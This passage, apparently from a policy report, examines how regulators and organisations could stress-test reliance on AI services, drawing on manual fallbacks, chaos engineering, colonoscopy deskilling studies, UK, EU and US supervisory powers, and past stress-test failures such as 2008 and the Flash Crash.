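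In October 2023, Cy-Phy 23, a Canadian exercise for operators of critical infrastructure, exposed siloed thinking and showed that too much attention went to digital defences and too little to the physical effects of a failure. Discussing the exercise, the security expert Jennifer Quaid told The Logic that there is no point in holding exercises unless they turn up weaknesses. The government published the report the following July, after several delays, so other operators who could have used its lessons had to wait.

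Leaving suppliers out of an exercise causes a less obvious problem. Quantum Dawn VII, in 2023, simulated an outage at a fictional supplier that financial firms used to trade US government bonds. Many institutions already had procedures for losing a critical supplier, according to the American Bankers Association's *SIFMA’s Quantum Dawn VII After-Action Report* (2024). That is reassuring about the firms, but a fictional supplier recovers on a scripted schedule. Only an exercise that includes the real supplier can show, for example, that it has three engineers on call when 400 customers need to speak to them.

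The most damaging failure is to learn a lesson from an exercise and never act on it. In October 2016, about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, the UK government's rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. It produced 22 recommendations, and the government had fully carried out only eight of them when Covid arrived. Organisers can guard against this by using the next exercise to check whether people have acted on earlier lessons. The US Treasury (2026) reports that the G7 exercise in May did this by testing improvements that earlier simulations and workshops had identified.

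### Do exercises improve real responses?

The best evidence from finance is a weakness that the UK sector found and later fixed. In 2013, 220 people from 20 institutions took part in the UK exercise Waking Shark II. Its report concluded that one organisation should oversee the banking sector's communications during an attack, according to ITPro's *Bank of England to simulate cyber attacks to test threat response*. By SIMEX18, the trade body UK Finance had a process for this, and participants agreed on public statements in under an hour. The Bank of England attributes this to improvements that the sector had identified in SIMEX16.

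This is good evidence that exercises can lead to changes that work in the next exercise, but weak evidence about real emergencies, because the organisers judged their own work and players expect a crisis on the day of an exercise. Research on health emergencies has a similar gap. A 2017 review by Skryabina and colleagues found that exercises tend to improve participants' knowledge and confidence, but that few studies had tracked participants through a real event.

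Comparing firms after a real outage would help show whether rehearsals work, but firms that rehearse a lot probably have better staff and bigger budgets anyway. Regulators could get a fairer comparison by choosing at random who rehearses first. SIMEX 22 involved 50 regulated firms, according to QA Financial. Suppose 25 of them had rehearsed a year before the rest, and an outage during that year had hit all 50. If 20 of the rehearsed firms and 15 of the others had stayed within their impact tolerances, chance alone could plausibly explain the gap. Regulators would need to pool results from several outages or use a finer measure than success or failure, such as how many minutes each firm took to switch to its fallback.

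## Testing live systems and manual fallbacks

An organisation can switch to its fallback promptly and still find that the fallback handles less than a tenth of the work, as UK air traffic control did on 28 August 2023 when the software that processes airlines' flight plans shut down. The software was conventional, but people had to take over from it at a busy time, as they would if an AI service failed.

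The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to the plan for one flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The software confused Deauville in France with Devil's Lake in North Dakota because both have the code DVL. It calculated that the plane would leave UK airspace before entering it, and shut down to keep bad data from reaching controllers. The backup ran the same software, processed the same plan and also shut down, about 20 seconds after the plan had arrived. Staff then entered plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800 or so. A second control centre also had terminals, but its staff had never learned to enter full plans.

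Controllers kept flights safe by letting far fewer planes take off. The automatic system was working again after six hours, and the last restrictions ended that evening. But NATS, which runs the service, found that passengers were waiting for replacement flights for the rest of the week.

### Why a written fallback is weak evidence

NATS had a manual fallback, and a plan that mentioned it would have been accurate. Shelby argues that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". A manual fallback needs enough staff who can still do the work without AI and practise it often. It can disappear without anyone changing the plan, for example if the nurses who used to sort referrals by hand retire and their replacements have only ever used the tool.

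A second AI model may not work as a fallback. Staff wrote their prompts for the first model, so the second may answer "high" where the queue software expects "urgent". It may also lack permission to open patient records. Even if it works perfectly, its provider may have to ration capacity when everyone switches to it at once.

Organisations can check for these problems with four tests, listed here from the safest to the riskiest:

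| Test | What it measures | When to stop | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay past cases through the substitute | Errors, speed and cost | After a number of cases fixed in advance | How it handles new kinds of case |
| Run the substitute in parallel | Disagreements, delays and missing permissions on live cases | If it slows the live service or takes an action itself | What happens when people act on its answers |
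| Insert faults into a small share of traffic | Whether the service notices and switches | If quality or waiting times pass a set limit | Whether the fallback can carry the full load |
| Withdraw the AI for a shift | Cases handled, errors and backlog | When the backlog reaches the most that staff can clear by a deadline | What happens if other organisations need the same help |

### Replays and parallel runs

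In a replay, nobody acts on the results. The invented hospital group could run 2,000 old referrals whose urgency doctors later confirmed through its second model. It should pay most attention to referrals that the first model sorted correctly and the second gets wrong, because patients would face these new errors after a switch.

Past cases may not include the one that causes a failure. The UK flight software had processed over 15 million flight plans in five years without this fault occurring. Even if such faults occur at random, that record is still consistent with one failure in every 5 million plans, or about one every 20 months.

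In a parallel run, the substitute model receives live cases at the same time as the current one, but only the testers see the substitute's answers. This works less well for AI agents, because each action an agent takes changes its later inputs. If testers block a substitute purchasing agent's order for saline, the next day's stock will reflect only the current agent's orders.

### Inserting faults

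Chaos engineering is the deliberate insertion of faults into working systems. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces the method to Netflix. In an example from *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (2017), a Netflix engineer diverts 0.3% of requests for 30 minutes. Half go to normal servers as a control group, and half go to servers on which every call to one service fails. The engineer then compares the two groups.

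Netflix limited the risk from its experiments with several rules, according to *Automating chaos experiments in production* (2019). Experiments ran only on weekdays between 9 am and 5 pm, and stopped automatically if customers were affected too badly. Together they could affect no more than 5% of traffic in any region, and none could run while engineers were moving traffic away from a region with problems. AWS sells a tool with a similar automatic stop. Customers define normal performance and choose an alarm threshold, and nobody can resume an experiment after the alarm has stopped it.

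Smaller services can't copy Netflix's percentages. If a service handles 1,000 cases an hour, a group of 0.15% gets three cases every two hours, while a group of 5% gets 50 an hour, enough to learn something in a day. But if staff can handle 300 cases an hour by hand, 50 will not create a queue. To create one, testers would have to remove the AI from more than 30% of cases.

The alarm should measure the quality of the work. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) caused AI agents' tools to return errors, wrong values or nothing. Depending on the model and the software around it, the agents still completed 88% to 97% of their tasks, compared with 95% to 100% without faults. But their average score for completing the task properly fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. An alarm that counted finished tasks would barely have reacted. The larger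 of the two models tested kept no more of its fault-free score than the smaller one.

The size of this drop is less certain than its direction. The researchers based their mix of faults on public bug reports, which over-represent lasting faults, and had another AI model do the scoring. They used invented tasks, so nobody was harmed. A hospital can likewise put invented referrals in the queue and remove them before anyone books an appointment. It should never deliberately mis-sort a real patient's referral to see whether a nurse notices.

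### Withdrawing the AI for a shift

Of the four tests, only a withdrawal requires staff to handle the full workload. Organisations understandably choose a quiet time for it, which makes the result look better. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that switched off its main information system from 2:00 to 3:30 am for an upgrade, after warning every department. Its emergency system handled 22 prescriptions, about one every four minutes. This was useful evidence that the emergency system worked, but not that it could handle the workload of a Monday morning.

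In a planned withdrawal, staff also don't have to find out what has failed. *Lessons learnt implementing a business continuity plan in critical care* (Lalmahomed, West and colleagues, 2019) describes an unplanned eight-hour failure in a London intensive care unit. Staff moved to paper as planned, but patchy network faults and the lack of a hospital-wide plan delayed diagnosis of the failure.

Testers should count errors as well as finished cases, because manual work can remove safety checks. *Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology* warns that hospitals lose electronic checks during downtime, including checks on patients' identity, and that staff can make mistakes when copying records back into the system. It recommends choosing in advance who makes the "go/no-go" decision and checking the records afterwards.

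### How long a backlog lasts

If the service that handles 1,000 cases an hour loses its AI for four hours, 4,000 cases arrive and staff complete 1,200 by hand. The other 2,800 are left waiting. New cases keep arriving after the AI returns, so only capacity above 1,000 an hour reduces the queue:

$$\text{Time to clear} = \frac{\text{cases waiting}}{\text{spare capacity per hour}}$$

| Spare capacity | Time to clear 2,800 cases |
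|---|---|
| 100 an hour | 28 hours |
| 200 an hour | 14 hours |
| 300 an hour | 9 hours 20 minutes |
| 700 an hour | 4 hours |

With spare capacity of 200 cases an hour, a test that runs from 8 am to noon causes delays until 2 am. If staff take cases in order of arrival, the longest wait is 2 hours 48 minutes, for a case that arrives 72 minutes after the test begins. The service would stay within a three-hour impact tolerance but breach a two-hour one.

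The stopping rule has to allow time to clear the queue. If managers want the queue gone within seven hours of the AI's return, they must stop the test after two hours, when 1,400 cases are waiting. They also need time to enter paper records into the computer. Hospital staff interviewed for *Understanding Antecedents of Nurses' and Physicians' Workaround Behavior Regarding Hospital Information Systems* described doing this after their shifts. If entering the 1,200 manual cases takes as much work as processing 300 new ones, the recovery takes 15.5 hours instead of 14.

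Temporary staff could shorten it if nobody else needs them. Ten such organisations might all plan to call the same agency, whose staff can handle 400 cases an hour in total and will stay until the queue is gone. In this example, each organisation has spare capacity for 200 cases an hour once its AI returns.

| | One organisation tests alone | All ten lose their AI together |
|---|---|---|
| Help from the agency, per organisation | 400 cases an hour | 40 cases an hour |
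| Cases waiting after four hours, per organisation | 1,200 | 2,640 |
| Time to clear them | 2 hours | 11 hours |

Ten separate tests would suggest a total backlog of 12,000 cases lasting two hours. In a shared failure, the backlog would be 26,400 cases and last 11 hours, even though every test result was accurate.

Permanent staff would avoid this competition but cost a lot. NATS estimated that it would need about 200 more people, at £10.75 million a year, to process 80% of the usual flight plans by hand, and that they would make more errors. The review estimated that the 2023 failure cost £75 million to £100 million in total. Even if the extra staff could prevent all of that cost, hiring them would save money only if such failures happened at least once every seven to nine years. The review agreed that hiring them was not justified, but told NATS to look for cheaper ways to keep more flights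 moving.

### Do people lose the skill?

The figure of 300 cases an hour is right only if staff still work as well as they did before the AI arrived. The best-known evidence that they might not is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The centres introduced AI that points out possible growths, then used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% in the three months after.

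Other changes may explain part of the fall. Poland suspended a screening programme during the study, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower detection, and more were men, which would raise it, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. Even with AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before the centres introduced AI. This suggests something besides lost skill, such as the heavier workload, may have reduced detection.

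Later studies found no lasting loss of skill. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years and found no decline in detection without AI. However, doctors may have improved with experience over that time, which could hide a loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI and after they had stopped. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be chance. The less experienced doctors did not get significantly worse either, although some performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

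Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. That would help little at the start of an outage, when staff are still used to the tool, as the doctors in the Polish study were. Those doctors also kept working without AI on some days. Staff whose AI is always on get no such practice and might lose more skill.

A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Hospitals are adopting the technology because it helps. In a US trial covering more than 334,000 colonoscopies at veterans' hospitals, adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where AI was available and fell slightly elsewhere, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. The hospital system decided to buy the devices for all its facilities, although the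 trial's first author, Jason Dominitz, considers the effect on unaided skill an open question. A service like this could turn its AI off on one randomly chosen day a month. Staff would get some practice working without it, and managers could see whether unaided results were getting worse.

### Switching a whole sector at once

Organisations rarely test a whole sector on live systems because the test could cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Stopping the test would not help customers who were already waiting. Netflix could automatically stop experiments on its own systems, but nobody controls all the banks, hospitals and AI providers in a sector. Taking part may also annoy a firm's customers and give an advantage to competitors that stay out.

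A coordinated switching test can start much smaller. On an agreed weekday, the ten organisations could each move 5% of their cases, excluding urgent ones, from provider A to provider B in the same minute. B would receive 500 extra cases an hour, compared with 10,000 if A failed completely. Testers can make up the difference by adding invented cases in steps. B can drop these first if its regular customers' requests slow down. The invented cases need to be as long and varied as real ones, or B will seem to have more spare capacity than it does.

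To run this test safely, the organisations need B's consent and one person with the authority to stop it for everyone, and they must send that person their error rates and waiting times as it runs. As at Netflix, there should be a limit on affected traffic, here applied to the sector's total, and no test should start during a real incident. Each organisation also needs enough of its own staff on duty to take back its 5% by hand, which is easy at 50 cases an hour.

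B could make the result look better by renting extra servers for the day. To prevent this, the organisers can agree with B on a month and choose the day themselves.

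## Who can require a test and what follows from the results

Provider B could refuse to take part in the switching test. UK financial regulators can give orders to a supplier only after the Treasury has designated it a critical third party, a company whose failure could threaten the financial system. By early December 2026 the Treasury had designated nine companies, none of which mainly develops AI models.

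### The UK dispute

The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026, accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach. It said that the Bank of England and the FCA "must conduct AI-specific stress testing", but set no deadline for this. It did give the Treasury a deadline, the end of 2026, to designate the major AI and cloud providers. HFW's *AI in financial services* points out that the Committee cannot impose obligations, so "must" had no legal force.

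Breeden replied for the Bank on 1 April and rejected the charge. The letter listed work going back to 2022, including a discussion paper on how existing rules apply to AI, principles for managing model risk, and a consortium of finance and technology experts. Breeden agreed that stress tests were useful for understanding AI and wrote that the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests. The letter gave no date for an AI-specific test. Most of the listed work was guidance, surveys and discussion, which cannot show whether a bank would cope without its AI.

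According to *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (Wiles, 2026), the Treasury and the FCA also rejected the charge. The Treasury was still gathering evidence and expected to make its first designations during the year. The FCA answered that its rules on conduct, governance and consumer protection already cover AI. It also pointed to its "Supercharged Sandbox", where firms can test AI on real data, as Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reported. A sandbox can help a firm find out whether its own tool works, but it can't show what would happen if many firms lost the same tool at the same time.

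In a speech on 30 June, Breeden sounded closer to the Committee. Breeden said that advances in AI that spring had surprised central banks, and that authorities should now treat disruption at many firms at once as more likely and improve their tools for testing it. Breeden also doubted that people could realistically check every action an AI agent takes, and said regulators must keep asking whether rules that treat all technologies alike are still sufficient. The Bank's 2027 test will focus on cyber-attacks, so it will give the Committee only part of what it wanted.

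The Treasury has also met only part of the demand for designations. The first four designations, all of cloud companies, took effect on 13 July. The Committee welcomed them but said the government might later need to designate specific AI firms (Lewis Silkin, *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime*, 2026). On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). The government expects the total to stay small.

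An AI developer is unlikely to join them before the Committee's deadline unless the Treasury has already privately approached one. A supplier has three months to make its case, and the Treasury then has up to three more to decide, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*. If the Treasury wrote to a developer in December 2026, the decision might not come until June 2027.

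### What regulators can demand

Once the Treasury has designated a supplier, the Bank and the FCA can gather information from it, assess its resilience and make binding rules for it, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The supplier must carry out resilience tests and scenario exercises, some of them with the financial firms it serves, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA and Bank of England agree new rules for third parties*. Regulators cannot fine a designated supplier, but they can criticise it publicly or restrict the services it provides to financial firms. Banning a large cloud company, however, would cause the disruption they want to prevent.

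These powers cover only services that matter to the financial system as a whole. Some designated cloud companies also sell access to AI models, but regulators could require tests of those models only if the models counted as such a service. The regulators are seeking views on how to recover the cost of this oversight until 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

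The EU has a longer list and can impose fines. Under DORA, the law behind the contract registers, its authorities have named 19 suppliers as critical. These include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as Bloomberg, IBM, SAP and Deutsche Telekom. An EU financial authority oversees each supplier and can demand documents and inspect its premises. If the supplier refuses, the authority can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day until it complies, for up to six months. A company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year would pay up to €1 million a day.

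The authority can only recommend repairs, however, and a supplier that rejects a recommendation must explain why. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to suspend their use of the service, after considering whether the suspension would endanger the banks' operations.

DORA also lets banks involve suppliers that are not on the list. Certain large financial firms must regularly hire experts to imitate attackers, and their contracts for critical services must require the supplier to cooperate. A bank could therefore bring an AI developer into such a test. But the testers look for security weaknesses, so they would probably miss a faulty update that made the model misread long documents.

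Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must evaluate those models and report serious incidents. But *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that a developer does not have to work out how the risks differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London, and probably could not. These evaluations therefore cannot replace a test of the banks that use the models.

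US bank regulators rely largely on the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 to examine companies that perform certain services for banks. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon cloud facility in Virginia. Such an examination covers one company's controls and does not test how its customers would cope if it failed them all at once. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that in October 2026 three top US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese AI and could control increasingly autonomous systems. The answers could help regulators choose a scenario, but they need not show whether a bank could manage if its AI stopped.

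The electricity sector has the strictest rules. Grid companies in the United States must study whether their networks would survive listed failures and write a plan to fix any weaknesses they find. Fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. But the rules cover those who own, operate or use the high-voltage grid, so they don't apply to a company that only sells demand forecasts.

### Testing several sectors at once

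None of these authorities can order a bank, a hospital, a grid operator and their shared AI provider to take part in one test. DORA comes closest, because it allows EU financial authorities to hold exercises that also test how finance depends on other sectors. But the scenarios are cyber-attacks, and the law does not oblige a hospital or an energy company to take part. In the UK, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires emergency services, councils and main hospitals to plan for emergencies, and electricity companies to cooperate with them. It does not cover banks or AI developers.

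A government could still assemble such a test from existing powers. Each regulator would tell its sector to run the same scenario on the same day, and a central team would combine the results. The AI provider is the hardest participant to secure. Until governments can compel it to take part, large customers could require it to do so in their contracts, as they already do for security tests under DORA. A hospital group has little bargaining power over a global AI company, but a country's whole health service might have enough.

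### What a bad result can lead to

If a test finds that four of ten banks have no working backup for fraud screening, the simplest response is to order those banks to fix the problem by a set date. UK regulators set a similar deadline in rules that took effect in March 2022, which gave financial firms three years to make sure they could keep important services within their impact tolerances. A provider might replace its model several times in three years, so a missing AI backup needs a shorter deadline. Regulators could ask for a basic manual fallback within a month and an independent second model within six months.

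Other weaknesses need different remedies:

| What the test finds | Remedy that fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback is too small | Reserve staff or computing capacity | It costs money while idle |
| Most firms' backups use one model | Limit on the share of critical work that depends on it | Some firms have to use a less accurate model |
| Wrong results go unnoticed | Regular checks by firms, and a duty on suppliers to announce changes | A supplier may not know about its own fault |
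| The second provider is overloaded | Agreed order of priority | Some customers have to wait |
| Many banks misjudge the same borrowers | More capital, then a corrected model | Capital leaves the error in place |
| Trading agents sell together | Trading limits or an emergency halt | These can stop buyers too |

More capital is the usual remedy in banking, and it would help in the earlier example of a credit model that approved too many bad loans. With about £1.2 billion more capital at the start, the invented bank would have ended the recession with the 11.5% ratio it expected and could have kept lending.

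Extra capital would do almost nothing for the four banks that lost their fraud screening. Releasing the payments that staff had no time to check would have cost each bank about £950,000 in fraud, or roughly 0.01% of the £9 billion of capital in the credit example. The banks could easily afford that loss. They lacked staff and working software, and doubling their capital would not have helped them clear more payments that day. A capital charge could still push a slow bank to act, but an order to hire staff or buy a second system would address the problem directly.

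Breeden drew a similar contrast in the June speech. When a bank fails financially, deposit insurance protects customers' access to their money, and the largest banks have debt that can absorb losses while they keep operating. Breeden asked whether banks need comparable protection for when their computers fail, such as a completely separate backup system, the ability to rebuild core systems from bare machines, or an arrangement for one bank to take over another's basic functions. Breeden gave the example of Ukraine's Power Banking programme, which was set up in 2022 to keep banking services available during blackouts. If an AI model failed, one bank could take over another's functions only if the rescuing bank did not depend on the same model.

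Limits on use need the most care, because ordering every bank to comply at once could itself cause a shared outage. Regulators could instead start with the work where wrong results do the most harm, then move the rest in stages as a second provider has capacity for it.

### Voluntary or compulsory, published or confidential

Voluntary tests let regulators start sooner, include companies outside their legal reach and get franker answers. But the firms with the most to hide are also the most likely to decline. If four of ten banks had no backup and three of those four declined, only one of the seven participants would fail, and the measured failure rate would be 14% instead of 40%. Regulators should therefore make the test compulsory for firms they already supervise wherever an AI failure could stop a critical service. They can invite all other firms to take part voluntarily and publish the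 names of those that refuse.

The case for publishing results rests heavily on the US bank tests of 2009. The Federal Reserve published results for 19 large banks and named the ten that needed more capital, and many economists credit this with helping to restore confidence. The US government had promised to supply the capital if investors would not, but nobody can promise to supply a hospital with trained nurses overnight. A published list of weak fallbacks would also help attackers. Goldstein and Sapra (2014), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results Be Disclosed?*, warned that publication can lead banks to make choices that look good in the test at the expense of sounder ones.

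In tests of AI dependence, regulators could publish the scenario, the method and the sector's total shortfall immediately, and give each firm its own results in private. Firms that share a weak provider also need to know that they do, since they may be each other's backup. Regulators could later name any firm that missed the repair deadline. By then the firm would have had a fair chance to fix the problem, and the threat of publicity would have given its managers a reason to.

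A pass mark makes a bad result hard to ignore, but it can also make firms less candid. In the Federal Reserve's capital tests, a bank's result helps determine how much capital it must hold. The Bank of England's market-wide exercises have no pass mark, which makes it easier for a bank to admit that it would stop lending to hedge funds.

A pass mark suits things that a firm can time or count, such as how long it takes to switch to a backup. It needs careful wording, because a bank could meet a 15-minute limit by switching to a product that runs on the same model that failed. Nobody yet knows how much similarity in AI agents' behavior is dangerous, so any pass mark for it would be a guess, and an exploratory exercise without one is the better choice for now.

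### When a test becomes a ritual

Critics can reasonably say that firms will learn to pass tests without becoming safer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Microsoft-funded research, warns that oversight of AI can become oversight in appearance only, because firms cannot see enough of how the systems behave. It criticises the EU's AI Act for rules so detailed that compliance tends to become box-ticking. It also says that firms have an incentive not to monitor their AI closely, because doing so produces evidence that a regulator could later use against them, while a firm that barely monitors can plead ignorance.

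A pass can also make people overconfident. Ireland's two largest banks passed an EU-wide stress test in July 2010, but the country needed an international rescue that November, largely because of its banks. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed the July 2011 test and needed a government rescue that October.

Without tests, however, firms would rely on untried written plans, which can be just as falsely reassuring. To improve firms' incentives, regulators could agree not to punish a firm for a weakness that it finds and reports itself, provided that it meets the repair deadline, and penalize only firms that fail to look for weaknesses or fail to repair them. Similarly, US pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

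Complacency is harder to prevent, but regulators can check test results against real outages, which firms cannot rehearse for. After the overlapping failures of 3 September 2026, they could have asked each bank how long it took to switch and compared the answer with its last test. If a bank had switched in 20 minutes in the test but taken three hours in the real outage, regulators would have good reason to distrust its other results and to run its next test unannounced.

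## Whether scenarios can anticipate failures that arise from interaction

A regulator can check a bank's test result against a real outage only if the outage resembles the test. Sceptics doubt that the most dangerous failures will resemble the tests. In an interaction failure, systems that each work as designed cause harm together. Sceptics argue that these failures come from combinations nobody listed, while a scenario tests only what its author imagined. If the sceptics are right, passing a test is weak evidence that a sector is safe from interaction failures.

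Suppose, for illustration, that a sector has a 20% chance of a dangerous weakness in a single component, such as a backup that won't start, and a 20% chance of one in the way its systems interact. Suppose also that a stress test would find the component weakness 90% of the time but the interaction weakness only 10% of the time. If the sector passes, the chance of a component weakness falls to about 2%, but the chance of an interaction weakness falls only to 18%. If the test found interaction weaknesses half the time, a pass would reduce that chance to 11%. The dispute is mostly about this detection rate, which nobody has measured.

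### Normal accidents

The sceptics' theory comes largely from *Normal Accidents* (1984) by the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Workers had left valves closed on the backup water supply. A relief valve then stuck open, but it appeared shut because the control-room light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

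Perrow argued that such accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems with two properties. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect one another in ways operators don't expect and can't see. The other is tight coupling, meaning that one event quickly leads to the next, with no slack in between. A nuclear plant has both properties. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely causes another to fail soon afterwards. Perrow also warned that safety devices can increase the risk, because each adds a part that can interact with the rest.

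Sharing an AI model adds complexity because it links otherwise unrelated services. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that a risk can arise from how technologies from different suppliers work together, and may appear only once a customer uses the product. AI also tightens coupling when it replaces staff who would have taken an hour to react. But not every use of AI is tightly coupled. The invented hospital group has six hours before a stopped referral tool causes harm, which gives people time to deal with an unexpected failure.

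The theory has two weaknesses as a guide for testers. Complexity and coupling are hard to measure, so almost any accident can seem to fit the theory afterwards. Researchers at Berkeley who studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant also found that some complex, tightly coupled organisations have very few accidents. They attributed this to constant training and a habit of reporting small errors.

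Even the accident at Three Mile Island had a precedent in 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators also cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the reactors' manufacturer warned that this could happen again, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. A test or plan can therefore miss a failure whose mechanism was already known, either by leaving it out or by including it with the wrong numbers. The sceptics' argument is strongest when the mechanism was unknown.

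### Why stress tests missed the 2008 crisis

On 19 August 2008, the International Monetary Fund wrote about Iceland's banks that "stress tests suggest that the system is resilient". The three largest had failed by 9 October. In *Stress-testing macro stress testing*, Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012) say they know of no system-wide test that identified the growing danger before the crisis. They conclude that the tests made matters worse by giving policymakers and markets a false sense of security.

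Bank stress tests left out the main mechanism, which was second-round effects such as banks' forced sales and cuts in lending. Experts agreed that tests should include these effects, but they depend on how people react and proved very hard to model. Without these effects, a model showed serious damage only if the tester assumed an enormous shock. Yet Borio and colleagues argue that a fragile system is one that an ordinary shock can break. In data on 43 banking crises in 30 countries, the crisis typically began before the economy shrank much, whereas the usual test began with a deep recession.

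Before the crisis, banks' tests also often wrongly assumed that new securities built from mortgages would behave like corporate bonds with the same credit rating. The researchers reran such a test from February 2007 with the highest default rates ever recorded for corporate bonds, and cut the prices of the remaining securities by three times the worst annual loss since 1990. The simulated losses were worse than the actual losses only for securities with the top rating.

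Testers who had found the right numbers in 2006 might still have struggled to convince anyone, because the numbers would have looked absurd. One measure of banks' distrust of each other, usually between 0.10 and 0.15 percentage points, rose above 3 points in the crisis. In *Macro stress tests and crises*, Alfaro and Drehmann (2009) studied a large sample of earlier crises and found that the great majority of scenarios based on past data were too mild unless the economy was already weak. The statistical relationships behind the models also tended to break down.

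In *The Meltdown Was Not an Accident* (2010), Perrow blamed the 2008 crisis on executives and officials who had ignored warnings and profited from the risks, and argued that it was not a normal accident. Other sociologists disagreed and pointed to the complexity of the new securities. If Perrow was right, the crisis is better evidence that people ignore warnings than that tests cannot find unknown dangers.

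### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are two companies that buy or guarantee US mortgages. From 2002 their regulator, OFHEO, ran a stress test every quarter to calculate whether they could survive ten years of falling house prices and extreme interest rates. Three prominent economists wrote that the risk of insolvency for a company meeting this standard was "effectively zero". Both companies reported more than enough capital in all 24 quarters of the test. In September 2008 the government took control of them, and their rescue eventually cost $187.5 billion.

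It was well known that borrowers default more often when house prices fall, but *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) found that OFHEO's stress test used the wrong numbers. House prices fell by 11% in the scenario but 18% in reality, and the scenario had them rising slightly for the first two and a half years, when new mortgages are increasingly likely to default. OFHEO had estimated default rates from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated the estimates. Actual defaults during the crisis were four to five times the forecast.

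The researchers reran the test on the companies' most common type of mortgage to find when a better version would have shown that they needed more than the legal minimum of capital:

| Version of the test | First warning |
|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008, when the companies failed |
| Default rates updated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Also with credit scores, local unemployment and other data | Second quarter of 2007 |
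| Also with the actual fall in house prices | Third quarter of 2006 |

Two years' warning would have been valuable, but even the best version of the test implied that the companies could have survived the same housing crash two years earlier with no capital at all, which Frame and colleagues consider implausible. The test counted only mortgages already on the books, but more than half of those that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Officials had considered including future loans but left them out because they decided that any assumptions about them would be too speculative. A test of AI dependence has the same gap if it covers only the agents that firms use today and not those they plan to add next year.

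OFHEO also had a legal reason not to change the model. The law required it to publish enough detail for anyone to reproduce the test, so any change called for a formal and politically risky revision. The test became a compliance exercise. A published test of AI models would go out of date much sooner.

This case shows that testers can get even a simple mechanism badly wrong. It is weaker evidence about interaction failures because the test covered only two companies and one familiar danger.

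### The Flash Crash

The US stock market's Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is a much better case for the sceptics. At 2:32 pm a fund manager started an automatic program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on an index of large US companies. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

This rule was reasonable if high volume meant many buyers. But fast trading firms were soon buying contracts and reselling them to one another. If the market trades 20,000 contracts in a minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next. If fast traders double the volume by trading the same contracts among themselves, the program sells 3,600, even though there are no new buyers. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the fast traders exchanged 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, while buy orders fell from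 about $6 billion that morning to $58 million.

A second shortage of buyers followed in individual shares. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) explains that firms that normally stand ready to trade had automatic systems that paused, "as they were designed to do", when prices moved too far. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9%, mostly within minutes, then recovered much of the loss. *The Flash Crash*, a study of trading records, found that high-frequency traders traded as they had on the three previous days and did not cause the crash. The official lesson, reprinted in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), is that interaction between automated programs "can quickly erode liquidity". Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some traders doubted the official account. US prosecutors later charged a trader in London with placing fake orders that day.

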